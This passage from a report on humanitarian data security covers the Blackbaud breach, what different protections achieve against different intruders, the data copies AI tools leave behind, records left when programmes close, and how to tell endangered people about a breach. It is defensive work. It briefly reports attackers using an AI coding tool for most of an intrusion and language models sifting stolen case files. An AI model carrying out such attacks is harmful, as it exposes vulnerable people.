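On 7 February 2020, an intruder logged in to Blackbaud's systems with one customer's password. The intruder moved freely from that customer's database into others, created new administrator accounts, and copied data until 20 May, when an engineer noticed a suspicious login on a backup server. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $49.5 Million Multistate Settlement with Blackbaud* (2023) puts the number of affected customers at over 13,000, while the FTC's complaint puts it in the tens of thousands. AP's *Nonprofit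 service provider Blackbaud settles data breach case for $49.5M* reports that the exposed data covered clients as well as donors. The data included health information.

Blackbaud's encryption had large gaps. Customers could type bank details and social security numbers into unencrypted fields, and the software didn't encrypt uploaded attachments. The backups were also readable and contained complete records, even from organisations that had stopped using Blackbaud years before, so changing suppliers may not have protected a charity's clients.

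The company paid 24 bitcoin, then worth about $235,000, for the intruder's promise to delete the data, but it could never confirm the deletion.

Blackbaud first told its customers on 16 July, almost two months after the discovery. It said the intruder had not taken bank details or social security numbers and that customers didn't need to do anything. The SEC (2023), which regulates US securities markets, found that employees learned within days that the intruder had taken some of this data but didn't tell the senior managers responsible for public statements. Blackbaud corrected the notice in October. By then many charities had concluded that they didn't need to warn anyone.

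Blackbaud paid $3 million to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the agency's findings, and $49.5 million to settle with 49 states and Washington, D.C. The two settlements equal about 5% of its 2022 revenue. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2022), confirmed that it had reprimanded Blackbaud but not fined it. The final order from the FTC (2024) may do more for the people whose records Blackbaud holds, because it requires the company to delete data it no longer needs and to keep a deletion schedule.

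### Which protections survive a stolen login

All three breaches raise the question of what a different design would have saved. The answer depends on what the intruder controls.

| Protection | Thief with a copied disk or backup | Intruder with one caseworker's login | Intruder with administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | Works | Works | Works |
| Deletion on a fixed date, including backups | Works for expired records | Works for expired records | Works for expired records |
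| Names and locations in separate systems | Works if the thief has only one | Fails if the login opens both | Fails if the same person runs both |
| Encryption with the key on the same system | Works only if the thief doesn't also get the key | Fails | Fails |
| Keys on a separate system that limits daily use | Works | Reduces the loss | Works only if someone else controls the limit |
| Access logs with alerts | No effect | Can end the theft early | Fails if the intruder can erase the logs |

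Only collecting fewer fields and deleting data limit the damage from a breach whoever the intruder is, and these measures also cost the least. An agency can't apply them equally to all its work. A food programme can record the nearest distribution point instead of a family's neighbourhood, and overwrite that entry whenever the family moves. A service tracing a woman's missing brother needs his name, his village and the place where she last saw him, and may need to keep these details for decades.

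An agency can store names and locations separately by keeping the table that links H-2087 to Amina Daro on one system and the table that links H-2087 to Block C on another. An intruder who copies only the second table learns that some household lives in Block C. In WFP's case, this could have separated the names from the neighbourhoods, provided that the intruder couldn't reach both tables through the same application. Staff who deliver aid to homes would still need both tables, so their logins would give access to names and locations together.

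Hashing would protect ID numbers no better than it protects names, because Palestinian ID numbers have only nine digits and a thief could try every possible number within minutes. A keyed hash adds a secret to the calculation. If the agency keeps the secret on another machine, the thief can't do this, but the agency can still check whether an ID number has been used before.

A public registration form could also encrypt answers on the applicant's phone before sending them. The agency would put the encrypting key in the form and keep the decrypting key on an internal computer that accepts no connections from the internet. That computer would collect the encrypted answers from the web server and decrypt them. Someone who broke into the server would get the old applications only in encrypted form. The intruder could alter the form to copy new answers, but would get only those submitted before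 the agency noticed. If WFP noticed within a day or two, as the whistleblower said, this design could have reduced the loss from years of registrations to a few days' worth. However, applicants couldn't look up or correct earlier answers and would have to fill in a new form each time they moved. The design also wouldn't help if the intruder got in through an employee's account inside the agency.

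Limiting how many records each caseworker can decrypt reduces the damage from a stolen login. Suppose a separate key service sets the limit at 200 records a day. In the 70 days that the ICRC's intruders went unnoticed, an intruder with one stolen login could have opened 14,000 records. That would still be a disaster for those families, but it is under 3% of the ICRC's 515,000. Changing the limit should require two people, so that no single administrator can remove it. The limit would also hinder staff when an emergency forces them to contact everyone at once.

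At Blackbaud, a separate encryption key for each customer would have been the most useful change. The intruder started with one customer's password, which should have given access to only that customer's data. Encrypting the backups and deleting former customers' records would also have helped. Two-factor login might have kept the intruder out, because a password alone would not have been enough. It would have been less likely to stop the ICRC's intruders, because they exploited the login software itself.

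Access logs can help an agency stop a data theft sooner, though they don't prevent it. If a caseworker who normally opens 15 files a day opens 2,000 on a Sunday night, the system should send an alert. Logs also show which records the intruder opened, so the agency knows whom to warn. They have to be kept on a separate system where administrators can add entries but not edit them. Logs are sensitive too, because a record of who opened a survivor's file reveals that the survivor has a file.

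### The copies that AI tools leave behind

Blackbaud never applied its deletion rules to the copies of data in its readable backups. AI tools create more such copies. If Amina's agency uses her caseworker's note of 12 May to train a model and lets an assistant search it, the note may exist in the case system, the training table, a test set, the assistant's search index, its conversation log and a backup of each. Deleting the note from the case system leaves the other copies in place.

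The search index is the easiest copy of beneficiary data to overlook because much of it looks meaningless. The software splits each note into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software looks for passages with similar numbers. Most systems store the original text next to the numbers, so anyone who steals the index can read the notes. The numbers alone can also reveal the text. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of passages of about 25 words exactly from their embeddings.

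If the assistant uses a master account, an intruder who steals that login can reach more data than one who steals any caseworker's password. The agency can attach the household code to every derived copy, so that one command deletes household H-2087 from the table, the index and the logs. The trained model still has to be handled separately.

Attacks are getting faster as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. They succeeded in only a few cases, but models have improved considerably since then. The ICRC's two-month delay in applying a fix was long even in 2021. Today an attacker can use a model to work out a flaw from the newly released fix, so an agency may have days, or less, to install it. Small charities should probably let a supplier install fixes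 automatically, even though an update will occasionally break something.

The size of a stolen archive protects the people in it much less than it used to, because thieves can now search it with AI. Most armed groups could not have read half a million case files. A language model can search them for everyone who mentions a detained relative, translate the results and sort them by village.

### When a programme closes

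Funding cuts have left many records without the staff who looked after them. McAdam and Janmyr (2026) report that UNHCR closed or merged 185 offices in 2025 and lost about 5,000 employees. The Norwegian Refugee Council closed its Guatemala operation in January 2026 after helping more than 29,000 displaced people there (Molina, 2026). In Gaza, WFP has announced cuts that will end food assistance for half a million people. In these announcements, none of the organizations explains what will happen to the records.

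An organization usually loses its main reason for keeping a family's location when aid ends, but nobody may be responsible for deleting the data. For example, the person who knew about the spreadsheet containing it leaves, the laptop goes to another project, and the survey account stays open because someone paid for the year in advance. Former employees' passwords may still work.

An internal audit by WFP (2023) suggests that local partners are badly prepared for data breaches. The auditors tested a small sample, 16 of 977 partner organisations, in countries including Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar. Of these, 90% had no inventory of the devices and cloud services that held beneficiary data, and an organisation that doesn't know where its data is can't delete it when funding ends. Over half had no retention rules and no procedure for wiping old computers, two thirds didn't use encryption, and half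 had no breach procedures. Several had lost equipment or had it stolen, but they treated this as missing property, without considering whose data was on it, and didn't tell WFP.

Deleting everything would also be a mistake. McAdam and Janmyr argue that destroying UNHCR's archives, which cover more than 70 years of displacement, would erase refugees' histories and make accountability harder. A refugee may need her file to prove where she lived or who her children are, and someone an agency wrongly excluded may need theirs to complain.

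Separating records by use reduces the conflict between deleting data to limit the damage of a breach and keeping records that may be needed later. The agency can delete phone numbers, current shelters and ration histories within months, once the final audit is over. It can archive papers on how it chose recipients after removing the names. Individual files that prove identity or family ties need a long-term keeper with the money and legal protection to guard them, and where possible the person should get a copy first. A domestic violence file may be too dangerous to hand to anyone unless the survivor asks for it.

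Encryption makes the last step easier. If the agency has encrypted each programme's data with a separate key, destroying every copy of that key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, including backups that nobody can find. Destroying the key doesn't affect spreadsheets that staff exported or notes they pasted into a chatbot. An agency has to set up this encryption while it still has engineers, and should include the cost of closing down in the original budget, since a donor who has just withdrawn is unlikely to pay for it. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data published a working draft, *Data Responsibility in Rapid Scale Down or Closure of Operations*, in February 2025, as the cuts were beginning.

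### Telling people in danger

WFP's messages told people in Gaza which types of data the intruder had accessed, that aid would continue, and that they didn't need to register again. They also warned against suspicious links and people posing as WFP. These warnings are useful against fraud, but they don't help a family that fears an attack on its shelter. Aaron Martin, a researcher who advises aid organisations, told Goldberg and Loy that it was unclear what people were supposed to do with the information "besides freak out".

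7amleh compares WFP's 17 days with a 72-hour benchmark, which is the GDPR's deadline for telling the regulator. The GDPR requires organisations to tell the people affected "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high, but it doesn't bind WFP, which is a UN agency. A short delay can be justified if announcing a weakness before fixing it would invite other attackers, though this mostly doesn't apply to WFP, which says it shut the platform down immediately. An agency that doesn't yet know the full extent of a breach can say so and send a second message later. Blackbaud instead reassured people before it knew what the intruder had taken.

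If someone stole the food list for Sarel camp, a useful first message might read:

> On 3 June someone copied our food list for Sarel camp. It has your name, your phone number and the block where you lived on 1 May. It does not have your interview answers. We do not know who took it. You will get food on the usual day. We will never ask you for money or a password. If this could help someone find you, you can talk to any nurse at the clinic. We can help you change your number or move. We will send more news on 10 June.

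The date of the location matters because a family that has moved since 1 May faces less danger than one that hasn't. The offer of help matters more, and the agency needs to have the SIM cards, transport and shelter places ready before it sends the message. In a place like Gaza, where almost nowhere is safe, the agency may have little to offer. People still have a right to know, and some may be able to change their phone number or warn a relative.

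A breach notice can itself put someone at risk. If Sami reads a message on Amina's phone about the theft of a file on survivors, he learns that she has spoken to a caseworker. The message about the food list can go to everyone in the camp, because receiving it reveals nothing. Survivors should hear about their own files face to face, from someone they already meet for another reason.

The ICRC worked in a similar way after its breach. It assessed the risk case by case and informed the people in most danger first, using phone calls, letters, hotlines and public announcements. Some teams travelled to remote communities to tell people in person. The work was slow and was still under way five months later. Most of the people reached wanted the ICRC to keep looking for their relatives.
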